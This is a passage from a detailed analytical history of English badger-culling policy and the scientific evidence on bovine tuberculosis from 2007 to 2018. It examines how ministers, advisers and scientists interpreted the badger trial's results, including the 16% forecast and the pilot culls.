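King, a chemist, at first told MPs that Miliband had approached him in the week the group's report came out. A few days later he corrected the date in a letter to the committee, *Badgers and TB in Cattle* (King, 2007). Miliband had raised the idea on 31 May, discussions about its scope began on 4 June, and King agreed on 11 June. Miliband therefore sought a second opinion after the group had sent ministers its draft and conclusion, but before anyone outside government could read them. Asking the chief scientific adviser about a contested and expensive policy was normal, but a minister might also do so after receiving advice he did not want. The record does not show which was Miliband's reason.

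King had no formal terms of reference. He understood his job as commenting on the science, and told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that his brief "did not extend to economic or other practical issues". He and his panel also left out cattle controls and vaccines, so they could assess whether removing badgers would reduce disease but not whether another measure would work better.

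The panel had five members: a badger ecologist, an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a specialist in cattle tuberculosis from Dublin and an Australian who had developed one of the main cattle tests. They had the group's report for at least three weeks and sent in comments before they met for one full day and two hours the next morning. The Australian member took part by telephone until about midnight his time. The meeting was short, but the members already knew the papers.

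King did not speak to the group at all, which is harder to defend. Its members first heard of his review on the morning it was published. King had opened his evidence to MPs with an example of his methods. He had once spent a day questioning a team that was studying BSE in sheep, and the DNA test that followed showed that they had been testing cattle brains. MPs asked why he had not questioned Bourne's team in the same way. King told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that this was unnecessary because he had their detailed report and was not challenging its scientific basis. He also said that the environment secretary had to decide when the advice became public.

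King delivered his report on 30 July. By then Gordon Brown had replaced Blair as prime minister, and Hilary Benn had replaced Miliband. Defra was dealing with floods, foot-and-mouth disease and bluetongue, another cattle disease, and it did not publish King's report until 22 October. Rooker said that the new ministers had "simply parked" it, without any ulterior motive. The group had last met ministers in February, and Bourne did not see one again until he met Rooker on the morning of 24 October. Asked that afternoon whether Rooker had accepted what he had to say, Bourne replied that Rooker had given him a cup of tea.

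### What King did with the numbers

King's main conclusion, as summarised in the British Ecological Society's *Chief Science Adviser*, was that removing badgers was the best option then available for reducing infection in wildlife. He reached it partly by treating the trial's results differently than the group did at several points.

He left out the results from the first year of culling because the time lag that had troubled government vets in 2003 suggested that changes in the first months had some other cause. Without that year, the benefit inside the culled areas is larger and the harm on neighbouring land is smaller. The table shows how this changes the previous section's calculations, using the same simple assumptions.

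| | All the data | Without the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns inside the culled area | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Breakdowns on neighbouring land | 25% more | 20% more |
| Ten culls of 100 km² over five years | 14 prevented | about 50 prevented |
| Area at which benefit and harm balance | 80 km² | about 45 km² |
| One cull of 300 km², with its ring | 8% fewer | 12% fewer |

The group had already published this analysis, but only as a secondary one. Its reply to King, in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Detailed Responses to King et al (2007)*, gives the reasons. Some infections found in the first year must have dated from before the culling, but these would dilute any real effect and so tend to hide harm rather than create the appearance of it. The first year is also when perturbation should be worst, and any real policy would have to go through it. If the ten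 culls had the measured first-year effects (7% fewer breakdowns inside, 47% more outside) followed by four years at King's figures, they would prevent about ten breakdowns rather than fifty.

The group had the better argument on policy, since any cull has to go through its first year. King's doubt about the biology was reasonable, because the estimated first-year increase on neighbouring land was very uncertain, with an interval from no change to more than a doubling.

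King told the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee that, by the group's own graphs, a cull of 300 km² would have "a significant effect on reducing TB in cattle" with 95% confidence. The group had drawn two graphs, one for each of its assumptions about distance from the boundary. King cited only the graph with a threshold of 265 km², which supports his statement. The other graph, with a threshold of 455 km², does not. A statistically significant effect can still be small, and Bourne called the difference at 300 km² modest.

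King's written report had set a much lower minimum, 100 km². The group could not find the evidence for that figure, and the trial had found little net gain at that size.

King then proposed using boundaries to reduce the harm. Coasts, large rivers and motorways would keep badgers from moving, and where there were none, a cattle-free strip at least a kilometre wide would leave roaming badgers no cattle to infect. The group had itself suggested using existing barriers but thought the affected districts had few of them, and it doubted that anyone could create cattle-free strips in cattle country. King gave no evidence for the one-kilometre figure, and the trial had measured harm up to two kilometres outside the culled areas.

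King's treatment of the harm is the most open to criticism. The group broke its results down by distance from the edge of the cull, and in three of the four bands outside the edge the confidence interval included zero. King's panel took this to mean that nobody could be confident of harm in those bands. But splitting a sample into small parts widens the interval for each part, even when the whole sample shows a clear effect. The group pointed out that the intervals for all five bands inside the culls also included zero. By King's reasoning, nobody could be confident that culling had a benefit there either.

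### Cherry-picking, or a different question

On 24 October, two days after King's report came out, he and the group's leading members gave evidence at the same hearing. Bourne accused King of "cherry-picking", according to the Daily Express' *Scientist accused over cull claims*. Woodroffe said that errors "pervaded" King's report, according to TheCattleSite's *Official Advice To Cull Badgers Was Hasty, Scientist Tells MPs*. Denis Mollison, the trial's independent statistical auditor, called the report "unbalanced and inexpert". King said this was mud-slinging and that nobody had told him which of his statements was wrong. He repeated that he was not disputing the science, only drawing a conclusion from it.

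Much of that reply was true. King used the group's own estimates and error ranges. The group had written in a journal article that year that culling was likely to help only if carried out systematically over large areas for several years. Mark Woolhouse, the epidemiologist on King's panel, had also sat on the 2004 review, and he pointed out that it had warned ministers to expect equivocal results.

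The charge still has some merit. Wherever the group's analysis offered a choice, King's reading favoured culling, in its treatment of the first year, the graph for large culls and the bands of neighbouring land. Each choice had a rationale, but they would seldom all favour culling by chance. If the panel had spent an afternoon with the group, it would at least have heard the group's reply about the distance bands before publication.

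Even so, the disagreement over numbers was small. On the assumptions in the table above, a 300 km² cull prevents 8% of breakdowns by the group's figures and 12% by King's, a difference too small to decide on its own whether to cull.

The larger disagreement was over which questions the scientists should answer. King concluded that a well-run cull could reduce cattle tuberculosis. The group agreed, and King reminded the MPs that Bourne had said on the radio that week that culling would work "partially". But the group had also asked whether anyone would in practice run such a cull in England and whether it would be worth the money. King thought officials should settle those matters, and that finding culling impractical or too expensive would not contradict his report.

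Bourne rejected that division of labour. The trial had shown that the way people cull determines whether disease falls or rises, so practicality was part of the scientific result. He had a strong case, since nobody can say whether culling reduces tuberculosis without specifying the cull. But King was right that "cannot" went beyond the data. The trial had measured the effects of ministry culls on areas of 100 km². The group's claim that farmers could not do better on larger areas was a forecast. The group had good grounds for it but had not tested it, and unlike the estimates, it had not been peer reviewed.

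### What the two sides agreed in December

At the hearing the committee's chairman, Michael Jack, asked how lay people were supposed to tell which view was right, and suggested that the two groups meet. King, Woolhouse and the badger ecologist Tim Roper then met Bourne, Donnelly and Woodroffe. In *Badgers and Bovine TB Report*, a letter to the committee dated 18 December, King (2007) reported agreement on "virtually all of the key scientific issues".

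Culling, they agreed, would reduce cattle tuberculosis overall in places where the disease was severe and persistent, on certain conditions:

- Cullers must be competent, efficient and coordinated.
- They must cover as large an area as possible, and at least 265 km² for 95% confidence of a benefit.
- They must continue for at least four years.
- The area should have barriers around it where possible.

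King also accepted the group's account of how culling disturbs badgers, which his October report had called plausible but not fully convincing. The group made a concession too, at least on paper, since the figure of 265 km² came from its more optimistic assumption and 455 km² does not appear in the letter.

King still disagreed with the group on several points. He wanted to leave out the first year, thought the benefit was more than modest and expected it to grow with continued culling. He did not believe that cattle controls alone would be enough. In arguing this, he attributed to the group a "very clear conclusion" that transmission from badgers was the major contributor to breakdowns, although the group had put the badgers' share at 30–40%. He ended by urging the committee to accept that "the scientific data support culling" and to treat cost and practicality as open questions. That phrase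 omits the four conditions attached to the support, which the scientists who ran the trial thought nobody was likely to meet.

### The committee's report and Benn's decision

The committee reported on 27 February 2008. It called King's failure to meet the group "unfortunate and unsatisfactory" and described ministers' reluctance to meet Bourne as disappointing and discourteous. It also told Defra to estimate the cost of the cattle measures.

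On culling, the committee recommended that Natural England, the agency responsible for licences, approve an application only if farmers could show that they would meet every one of the December conditions. The UK Parliament list of its recommendations describes the group's work as the only robust evidence on which a cull could take place. The committee also said that applicants should expect to pay for the cull themselves, and that Defra should monitor the effects on cattle and badgers and publish them. This was a sensible way to handle a conditional result, because it kept the conditions without treating them as a refusal. However, Natural England would have to judge in advance whether farmers would still be culling in year four.

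Benn had to make the decision, and in February he told the NFU's conference that he would weigh the science, the impact, the practicality and public acceptability. Farmers heckled him and booed when he mentioned public acceptability, according to BBC News' *Farmers heckle Benn over TB plans* (2008). He had planned to decide by the end of April but asked for more time.

On 7 July he announced that the government would license no culling to control tuberculosis in England. "While such a cull might work, it might also not work," The Independent quotes him as telling the Commons. He said a cull could make the disease worse if people did it badly or did not keep it up. Public opposition and unwilling landowners would make those failures more likely, and he did not think it right to take the risk. He committed £20 million over three years to developing vaccines for cattle and badgers, and invited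 farmers to join a new partnership group.

Benn cited the group's conclusions, the committee's report and his discussions with farming, veterinary, wildlife and conservation bodies as evidence, but not King's report. Unlike the *Sunday Times* version of Miliband's letter, Benn's statement included the result for large culls and the doubts about delivering them. Krebs thought Benn had made the right decision. In comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *experts comment on the DEFRA announcement on Bovine TB*, Krebs accepted that culling could reduce the disease, but only on a scale that was neither practicable nor acceptable.

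Benn's use of the committee's report was less straightforward, because the committee had been willing to license culls that met the conditions. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2008) records that when an MP accused him of ignoring this, he replied that the science and the practicality showed that culling "will not contribute", and cited Bourne. Ten days earlier he had told the House that a cull might work, so his wording had hardened, much as the group's had the year before.

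Four years later, in *Badgers and TB*, Benn (2012) explained more fully that he had considered public acceptability partly because protests and refusals would determine whether cullers could do the job properly. Activists had halted work in one part of the trial, so this was a fair inference, but it also let him treat a political objection as a practical one. In Defra's 2006 consultation, 95.6% of responses had opposed culling, a share increased by an organised campaign. Cassidy doubts that this had much influence until Brown's government took over.

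Benn's refusal to cull came closer to following the trial's advice than any earlier decision on culling. Yet Miliband had nearly the same evidence a year earlier and, if the press reports were right, was preparing to allow a cull. The trial gave Benn good reasons to refuse but did not oblige him to.

On 23 July the committee called the policy deficient in the short term, according to BBC News' *No-cull badger policy 'deficient'* (2008). Jack said in TheCattleSite's *UK Gov Down Plays Seriousness of Cattle TB* (2008) that members had unanimously found Benn's response "less than satisfactory".

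Benn had said that the government might think again in exceptional circumstances, or if new scientific evidence appeared. According to *Bovine TB*, a TheCattleSite news report that shares its title with the government guidance, the National Beef Association already had a plan for a cull in the south-west, in a 1,400 km² area bounded by coast, rivers and trunk roads. Its members would need about 1,450 licences and would cover 70% of the land, about the share on which the trial's staff had been allowed to trap. As written, the plan met the conditions on size and boundaries. But the Independent Scientific Group doubted that farmers could carry out a cull together year after year, and the trial had never tested this.

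## 2010 to 2013: the trial is cited in favour of culling

Benn's refusal to license culling lasted until May 2010, when the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed a coalition. Their programme promised a "carefully managed and science-led policy of badger control" where the disease was worst. Defra consulted in September 2010 and again in July 2011, and on 14 December 2011 the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced two pilot culls (Ouseley, 2012, *SSEFRA v The Badger Trust*, High Court). The coalition had promised badger control before it consulted, so the evidence was more likely to shape the culling than to prevent it.

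The government's main evidence for culling was the badger trial, whose scientists had advised against it. Defra's *New measures to control Bovine TB in badgers*, which announced the first consultation, presented the trial as proof that culling would reduce cattle disease if it met much the same conditions that King and the Independent Scientific Group had agreed on in December 2007. The group had doubted that anyone would meet those conditions, but the coalition, like King, did not treat that doubt as part of the science. The government also had newer data, which were more favourable to culling than those in the group's final report.

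### After the last cull

Ministry staff stopped culling in October 2005, but vets kept testing the herds. In *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling on Cattle*, Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2010) compared breakdowns up to July 2009 in and around the ten culled areas with those in and around the ten matched unculled areas. They treated the culling period as ending a year after the final cull, when another would have been due, and divided the time after that into half-years.

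Inside the culled areas, breakdowns had been 23% lower during the culling period. Over the next five half-years they were 53%, 41%, 49%, 28% and 35% lower, and in the sixth there was no detectable difference. On neighbouring land the extra breakdowns disappeared once the culling period ended. Jenkins and colleagues suspected that the surviving badgers had returned to smaller ranges within about two years, while their numbers took much longer to recover.

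In their worked example, a circular cull of 150 km², about three-quarters of the net benefit comes after culling stops. Without culling, the area and the 2 km ring around it would have 187 breakdowns in seven and a half years. Over its five years, the cull prevents 17.4 breakdowns inside the area and causes 12.1 in the ring, a net reduction of 5.3. The net reduction over the next two and a half years is 17.3, which brings the total to 22.6, or 12% of the 187.

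The new data also changed the estimate of how large a cull must be. The smaller of the group's two thresholds for 95% confidence of a benefit, 265 km², had depended on the benefit growing with distance from the boundary. Jenkins and colleagues found no clear trend with distance and dropped it from the calculation, but the good results from the years after culling still lowered the threshold to 141 km². This is presumably why Defra set a minimum of 150 km² for licences. However, at 141 km² the confidence interval only just excludes an overall increase in TB. To be confident of a reduction of even 10%, cullers would have to cover 568 km².

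Jenkins and colleagues still advised against culling because of its cost. At £27,000 for each breakdown avoided, the 150 km² cull would save about £610,000, while five years of cage trapping by government staff would cost £2.14 million. Defra had estimated that farmers could do the culling for about £560,000, slightly less than the savings. That estimate left out training and coordination, and Jenkins and colleagues thought that without them, culling by farmers would very probably increase disease.

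Ministers were right that the evidence for culling had improved. The British Ecological Society's *New Report Casts Doubt on Effectiveness of Badger Cull* quotes Donnelly as saying in February 2010 that the effects had disappeared four years after the last cull. But her conclusion rested mainly on the estimate for the sixth half-year, whose confidence interval ran from 37% fewer breakdowns to 91% more. By September, Defra had data for another year, in which the benefit persisted. A later review, *Bovine Tuberculosis in Britain and Ireland*, reports that the benefit lasted between five and eleven years.

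### Where the 16% came from

Defra's forecast covered five years of culling and the four years afterwards. If the post-cull effects in the 150 km² example last four years instead of two and a half, the cull prevents 33 of 224 breakdowns, or about 15%. The official figure was 16%. The December 2011 policy, which Ouseley quotes, used a higher background rate of disease and gave this as 47 of 292 breakdowns prevented. Defra expected cullers to kill 1,000 to 1,500 badgers, or 21 to 32 for each breakdown prevented.

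In a House of Lords exchange in November 2010, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Bovine Tuberculosis Debate* (2010), Krebs asked whether the minister accepted his own officials' estimate of a 16% reduction in bovine TB, which would leave "84 per cent of the problem unaffected". The minister accepted it but pointed to a 28% reduction inside the culled areas. When Krebs asked whether the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir John Beddington, agreed with culling, the minister replied only that the government had consulted him.

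On 4 April 2011 Defra's chief scientist, Sir Bob Watson, met a group of scientific experts. According to Defra's press release *Update on measures to tackle Bovine TB*, they concluded that a cull that met the trial's strict criteria would reduce cattle TB by an average of 16% over nine years, in an area of 150 km² and the 2 km ring around it. Its notes add that the actual reduction would depend on the size of the area, the amount of disease and the number of badgers removed. Krebs told the Lords in 2012 that he had taken part in Watson's review of the evidence, so at least one of the scientists who accepted the forecast opposed the culling policy.

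Spelman gave the Commons the forecast in July 2011, in a sentence that began "Scientists agree" (Parallel Parliament, 2011). The sentence was accurate and included the area, the ring, the nine years and the condition that cullers must follow the trial's criteria, but a listener could easily take agreement on the forecast for agreement on the cull. She repeated it almost word for word in December. In the debate that day, she also told an MP it was "indisputable" that the original trial had seen an average reduction of 16% (Parallel Parliament, 2011). The 16% was a forecast for a larger cull than any in the trial, and it included four years without culling.

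Spelman also gave no range. Ouseley's judgment mentions estimates between 12.4% and 17.7%, but that range is too narrow to reflect the statistical uncertainty. Jenkins and colleagues' confidence interval excluded harm only for culls larger than 141 km², so for a 150 km² cull it must have run from barely above zero to over 20%. Defra had also left the interval off its headline figure in 2003, when the result was unwelcome.

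### What each number measured

By the autumn of 2012, the first cull licence had been issued and the argument over numbers had reached the scientific press. Mark Woolhouse, who had sat on King's panel, and James Wood, a Cambridge epidemiologist, wrote to *Nature* that the trial had "roughly halved" cattle TB in the culling area. The NFU published their letter on its website. It had been quoting a reduction of 30%, which Krebs called "a dishonest filleting of the data" in Parallel Parliament's *Bovine Tuberculosis Debate* (2012).

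| Statement | Place | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB falls by 16% (Spelman) | A 150 km² cull and its 2 km ring | Nine years: five of culling and four after | Similar unculled land over the same years |
| 84% of the problem remains (Krebs) | The same | The same | The same |
| TB fell by 28% (the minister in 2010) | Inside the trial's culled areas only | The culling years and several years after, averaged | The matched unculled areas |
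| TB roughly halved (Woolhouse and Wood) | Inside the trial's culled areas only | After four to seven yearly culls | The matched unculled areas |

All four statements can be true. The first two are the same forecast, since 16 and 84 add up to 100. The NFU's 30% is probably the 28% rounded up. It is relevant to a farmer deciding whether to join a cull, whose herd would be inside the area, but it is misleading as a measure of the whole policy because it leaves out the neighbours.

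Krebs's 84% should also be read with care, because badgers don't cause all breakdowns and so no badger cull could prevent them all. The group had put the badgers' share at 30–40%, and a 16% cut would be roughly half of that. But Krebs was right to add that the 16% is a reduction from a rising trend. Officials expected breakdowns to rise by 3% a year under the existing controls, or about 30% over nine years, so a 16% reduction from that level would still leave about 10% more breakdowns than at the start.

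Woolhouse and Wood were referring to the half-years just after the culling period, when breakdowns were 41% to 53% lower. They argued that averages over the whole trial understate what culling can do, because they include early data from before any effect was likely and late data from long after culling had ceased. King had used the same argument to leave out the first year, and they extended it to the end of the trial. But the half-years they chose also showed the largest reductions, and picking the best part of a noisy series tends to exaggerate an effect. In the first of them, the interval ran from 21% to 72% lower. Their letter did mention the temporary increases outside the culled areas, but the word "halved" was bound to be repeated more often.

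### From ministry staff to farmers

The trial had tested cage trapping by ministry staff, at public expense. The coalition's July consultation, Defra's *Bovine TB and Badger Control* (2011), instead proposed licensing groups of farmers and landowners to cull at their own expense. They could trap badgers in cages, but Defra expected them to rely mainly on "controlled shooting", the shooting of free-running badgers in the field, often at night.

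Handing the work to farmers mattered because the trial's benefit depended on coordination. Ministry staff had usually finished a cull in 8 to 11 nights, but farmers would have up to six weeks. Defra's advisers chose this untested limit by weighing limited evidence against the need for a workable policy. The December policy document acknowledged that farmers' ability to deliver an effective cull was "a matter of judgement, not science", a phrase that Mary Creagh, Labour's environment spokeswoman, read out to MPs (Parallel Parliament, 2011). Bourne had argued in 2007 that this judgement was part of the science.

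Defra wrote the trial's lessons into the licences. Cullers needed access to at least 70% of the land, and 90% had to be accessible or within 200 metres of accessible land. They had to cull for at least four years and deposit the whole expected cost in advance, plus a 25% contingency. If they gave up, the government could enter the land, finish the cull and charge them for it. These rules addressed the group's fear that farmers would abandon a cull halfway. They were a better safeguard than most of the public argument suggested, but they couldn't ensure that farmers culled effectively.

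The switch to shooting was a bigger gamble. In July 2011, seven members of the Independent Scientific Group wrote to *The Times* that there were "no empirical data" on the cost or effectiveness of controlling badgers by shooting. Spelman replied to such objections that people routinely shoot deer, foxes and rabbits. Ben Bradshaw, who had halted reactive culling as a minister in 2003 and was now in opposition, said officials had always advised him that shooting would not kill enough badgers to make any difference.

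Shooting too few badgers could increase cattle TB. In the trial, cattle TB rose where culling had reduced signs of badgers by 10–35%, and gradually fell where it had reduced them by 69–73%, according to The Conversation's *Badger cull didn't kill enough badgers to be effective*. Defra therefore required cullers to remove at least 70%. The trial did not show at what point between 35% and 69% the effect changes from harmful to beneficial.

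Meeting a target of 70% also requires knowing how many badgers there are. Krebs told the Lords that in October 2012 a minister said cullers would kill 500 to 800 badgers in each pilot area. A few days later the planned total for the two areas was 5,530. If 5,530 was 70% of the badgers, killing 500 to 800 in each area would have removed between 13% and 20% of them, which is within the range where the trial had found more disease in cattle.

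Defra had already responded to concerns about dispersal. In April 2011 it published a web page, *Bovine TB and badger culling myth busted*, about media reports that free shooting could scatter infected badgers. The page replied that, in the trial, the harm on neighbouring land had disappeared 18 months after culling stopped. But the trial's staff had shot badgers in cages, so its results could not show what shooting them in the open would do.

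The change in who paid also affected the result. Trapping by government staff would have cost more than it saved, even on the official forecast. Preventing 47 breakdowns at £27,000 each would have saved £1.27 million, while the trapping would have cost £2.14 million. Culling made financial sense only if someone could do it much more cheaply. Ouseley records that the government had rejected a cull run by its own staff as unaffordable.

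The cost-benefit annex to Defra's *Bovine TB and Badger Control* (2011) estimated the gains and losses for a 350 km² cull with some badger vaccination around it. Farmers inside the area, who would do the culling, would pay £1.38 million and save £1.32 million, while the government would spend £1.02 million and save £2.94 million. The farmers' loss would give them a reason to stop early, which the trial had suggested was dangerous. Defra relied on the licence conditions to keep them from stopping.

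The annex estimated that the whole scheme would have a net benefit of £1.78 million. It generously assumed that four years of culling would have the same effect as the trial's five, and that shooting would have the same effect as trapping. It also assumed that coasts, motorways and similar barriers would enclose half of each area, which Defra admitted "may be unlikely". The estimate left out the cost of policing. By December, according to Creagh, Defra's estimate of that cost had reached £2 million for each area, enough to wipe out the net benefit. Spelman answered that the pilots would establish the real cost and that nobody should extrapolate from them.

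In October 2012, the government postponed the pilot culls until 2013. Krebs said this was because the farmers, who were paying shooters for each badger, had budgeted for 1,300 and then learned that they had to kill more than four times as many.

### Critics and defenders

Woodroffe and Donnelly had already made their scientific objection in their 2010 paper with Jenkins, where they wrote that the measured effects applied only to culling as the trial had conducted it. They also still shared the group's doubt that a more efficient method would help much. Krebs accepted the official forecast but opposed the policy because he thought the benefit too small and too slow to justify the effort and risk. In December 2013 he was still calling 16% "only a rough guide" (Parallel Parliament, *Badgers*, 2013), although Godfray and colleagues had by then endorsed the estimate in their neutral summary of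 the evidence.

Ian Boyd, who succeeded Watson as Defra's chief scientific adviser, defended the cull with the chief vet, Nigel Gibbens. In *DEFRA sets out science behind a badger cull*, they told farmers that culling works only under the trial's conditions and would not halt the disease alone. They gave the 16% as an estimate of what culling "could" achieve. They also said the pilots might do better than the forecast because rivers and motorways would limit badger movement.

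Some evidence supported that hope. A trial in four areas of Ireland, partly isolated by coasts and rivers, had reported reductions of 51% to 68% over five years. The cullers there used snares, and more landowners cooperated. But the trial had no unculled areas for comparison and did not assign treatments at random. Jenkins and colleagues also pointed out that such natural barriers are scarce in the affected parts of Britain.

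Woolhouse and Wood also argued that a small cut in transmission can matter a great deal over decades. The epidemic grows if each infected herd passes the disease to slightly more than one other herd on average, and shrinks if it passes it to slightly fewer. If a small cut turned the 3% annual rise into a 1% annual fall, there would be 18% fewer breakdowns after twenty years than at the start, instead of 81% more. The principle is sound, but the trial could not show whether culling would cut transmission enough to make the epidemic shrink. The government also planned to cull only in limited areas for about four years, after which the badger population would recover.

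Boyd's broader defence, in Defra's *TB Science Workshop report* (2013), was that policy mixes scientific evidence with economics, social concerns, practicality and politics. He said this was why England, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland had reached different policies from the same evidence. That is a fair account of how ministers decide, but it fits badly with the slogan of a "science-led" cull, since the trial supplied a forecast and did not determine whether to act on it.

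The courts did not test the use of the evidence either. The Badger Trust, a campaign group, argued in 2012 that the law allowed culling to stop the disease spreading to new places but not to reduce it where it was already present. Mr Justice Ouseley rejected this. The trust had not claimed that the policy was irrational, so he treated almost all of the disputed science as irrelevant to the case.

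An independent panel would judge whether controlled shooting in the pilots was effective, humane and safe, with "effective" meaning that it removed enough badgers. Spelman told MPs in July 2011 that the pilots were not about the wider science, because the trial had already established it. She expected the evaluation to take weeks or months, which is far too short for any change in cattle TB to appear. The members of the Independent Scientific Group who wrote to *The Times* had asked for well-designed monitoring of the consequences, since nobody had yet measured how a cull by farmers affects the disease.

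## 2013 to 2023: culling spreads and its effect is hard to measure

Contractors working for farmers began the two pilot culls at the end of August 2013, in west Somerset and west Gloucestershire. They had six weeks to remove the required 70% of badgers, mainly by shooting. Defra had appointed an Independent Expert Panel to judge the method and report before ministers decided on culls elsewhere. Five years later there were 32 cull areas in ten counties. Cullers killed 32,601 badgers in the 2018 season, according to Farmers Weekly's *More than 32,000 badgers killed in fight against bovine TB*, about three times as many as ministry staff killed in the whole badger trial.

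### The pilots miss their targets

Government scientists estimated what share of the badgers the contractors had killed by collecting hair on barbed wire, identifying individual badgers from it and checking how many of them were among the dead. The panel used this work in its March 2014 report and concluded that shooting had removed less than 24.8% of the badgers in Somerset and less than 37.1% in Gloucestershire, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *No binding assurances about badgers, says Court of Appeal* (2014). With cage trapping included, The Conversation gives estimates of 37–51% and 43–56%. Both ranges fall in the gap the trial left between light culls, which did harm, and thorough ones, which helped.

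The panel also concluded that between 7.4% and 22.8% of the badgers shot were still alive five minutes later, above the pilots' limit of 5%. The National Farmers' Union objected in its own document, *The Independent Expert Panel report*, that the panel had counted the time taken to confirm a death as the time the badger took to die. The panel was satisfied that shooting was safe for the public.

Owen Paterson, the environment secretary, responded in the Commons on 3 April, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 3rd April 2014* (2014). He said that shooting had been accurate "in the majority of cases" and that 68 of 69 badgers had died virtually instantly. That figure is incompatible with the panel's range, so his 69 badgers must have been a subset. On effectiveness, he pointed out that ministry staff had removed only 32%, 37% and 39% of the badgers in three of the trial's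 ten areas in the first year, but that those areas had still contributed to the later fall in cattle disease.

The comparison was accurate, but it left out that the trial's first year probably did net harm. Ministry staff had also finished each cull in 8 to 11 nights, while the pilots continued into late November.

Paterson decided to continue the two pilots and hold back the other culls. He had planned up to ten new areas that year and 40 over four years, according to The Independent's *Badger cull 'not safe, effective or humane', says Defra*. Continuing the pilots was more defensible than his opponents allowed, because the trial had suggested that stopping early could do harm, and Nigel Gibbens, the chief vet, advised him that stopping would greatly increase the risk of disease. That argument did not support starting new culls with a method that had just failed its test, and Paterson started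 none in 2014.

### The end of the panel

Defra did not keep the panel for the second year. The Badger Trust went to court, arguing that Defra had promised not to extend culling until the panel had found shooting effective, safe and humane, or at least until ministers had considered the panel's evaluation. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in October 2014. The judges held that the "pilot" in Defra's policy meant the first six weeks of culling, and that Defra had not promised the panel any role after it had evaluated those weeks.

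The pilots had a target, but Defra had not committed itself to any particular action if cullers missed it. In its defence, Defra said it had adopted most of the panel's recommendations and would continue monitoring, with an independent audit. But it also dropped hair trapping, its best measurement and the one that had revealed the first year's shortfall, and it no longer had the people who had interpreted the results.

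### Counting dead badgers

Officials now judged culls mainly by whether contractors had killed a minimum number of badgers, meant to reduce the population by 70%. In 2014 contractors reached the minimum in Somerset but not in Gloucestershire. At the end of 2015 the environment secretary, Elizabeth Truss, announced that all three culls, now including one in Dorset, had met their targets. The press release, *Bovine TB eradication strategy delivering results*, gave the chief vet's advice that farmers could cull well enough to be confident of reducing disease. Natural England licensed seven more areas in 2016.

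A minimum number of badgers to kill is useful only if the population estimate behind it is accurate. If officials think an area has 1,000 badgers and it has 2,000, contractors can meet a target of 700 and leave 65% of the badgers alive. In 2012 the expected kill for the pilots rose more than threefold within days, so errors this large were quite possible.

Even a correct badger count would not have measured the effect on cattle. Ministers reasoned that the new culls would reduce cattle disease because they removed 70% of badgers, as had the culls that reduced it in the trial. This assumes that the contractors' slower shooting has the same effect as the trial's trapping, which nobody had tested. In Dorset, the cullers met their target, but a later study found no reduction in cattle disease after two years. Two years may have been too short for an effect to appear, but the badger count could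 not show whether it was.

### Why the roll-out could not repeat the trial

Donnelly, Bento and colleagues (2015), in *Exploration of the power of routine surveillance data to assess the impacts*, warned that the effect of the new culls would be harder to evaluate because culling was not randomly assigned to areas. Farmers applied to cull where disease was bad enough to justify the expense and enough neighbours would cooperate. Those areas may differ from others in how farmers trade cattle, how carefully they keep badgers out of barns, and whether disease has already peaked.

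The unculled land also kept shrinking. In 2018 culls covered 39% of the high-risk area, the part of England where the disease is most common. Each new cull could take in land that researchers had been using for comparison, including the neighbouring land where they would look for harm from perturbation. By the third year of the Dorset cull, only 38% of the ring around it could still be monitored, according to *Bovine TB in cattle* (2019), a yearly report from the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), the part of Defra that tracks the disease.

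The government also changed how it dealt with cattle in the cull areas. Farmers there received advice on biosecurity from 2014. From April 2017, the government required a blood test in addition to the skin test in areas with at least two years of culling. In the fifth year of the Gloucestershire cull, the skin test found 76 infected cattle and missed another 168 that the blood test found. Slaughtering those animals should prevent later breakdowns, and a researcher who compares culled with unculled areas will count that as a benefit of culling.

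Defra could have avoided much of this difficulty by drawing lots for the order in which suitable areas started culling, since it was introducing culls over several years anyway. Some farmers would have waited a year or two longer, and the areas still waiting would have served as a fair comparison.

### Two areas, two years

Government scientists and Christl Donnelly, the trial's statistician, used the data they had to compare each pilot area with ten unculled areas (Brunton, Donnelly and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing the effects of the first 2 years of industry‐led badger culling*). A computer generated more than 6,000 candidate comparison areas for each pilot and ranked them by past breakdowns, the number and size of herds, distance from the pilot and how much of the land had been in the trial's proactive areas. The researchers then used a statistical model to adjust for the remaining differences.

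Before adjustment, the first-year data showed no difference in Somerset and only a weak one in Gloucestershire. After adjustment, breakdowns were 21% lower in Somerset and 58% lower in Gloucestershire. On neighbouring land, they were 38% higher around Somerset (interval 9% to 75%) and about the same around Gloucestershire.

The Gloucestershire result is hard to take at face value. By APHA's count, herds there had 39 confirmed breakdowns both in the two years before the cull and in its first two years. If culling cut breakdowns by 58%, there would have been 93 without it, more than double the earlier number. The adjustment must account for most of the effect. The same calculation for Somerset gives 58 breakdowns without culling, close to the 57 in the previous two years, so that estimate is more plausible.

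The Somerset figure has a different weakness. Its published interval runs from 13% to 28% lower, but the figure is based on 46 breakdowns inside the cull area, and chance variation in a count that small should give an interval of roughly 41% lower to 5% higher. The method used to calculate the error probably works badly when each comparison has only one culled area.

Brunton and colleagues wrote that it would be "unwise" to draw general conclusions about the policy from two areas over two years.

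### "Delivering results"

On 13 September 2018 APHA published yearly bovine TB figures for the first ten cull areas. George Eustice, the farming minister, said the same day that falls in Gloucestershire and Somerset were evidence that the government's strategy was "delivering results" (Defra, *New data shows drop in bovine TB*). He told Parliament that the rate of new breakdowns had dropped from 10.4 to 5.6 per 100 herds a year in Gloucestershire and from 24 to 12 in Somerset, and announced licences for eleven new areas.

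The scientists who compiled the figures had written in their introduction to APHA's *Bovine TB in cattle* (2018) that "these data alone cannot demonstrate whether the badger control policy is effective". They explained that they were still comparing the culled areas with unculled ones and adjusting for other differences. Eustice's statement to Parliament left out this caveat. The press release promised a full scientific paper "in due course" but did not explain why one was needed. That month, a Zoological Society of London report, ZSL (2018), put the minister's claim next to the caveat.

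This is a clear case of selective citation, because the scientists had ruled out the minister's conclusion in the document he was quoting. The choice of years also favoured his conclusion. The table gives the figures as APHA revised them a year later. The rates cover only the time when herds were free of restrictions, since a herd already under restrictions cannot have a new breakdown.

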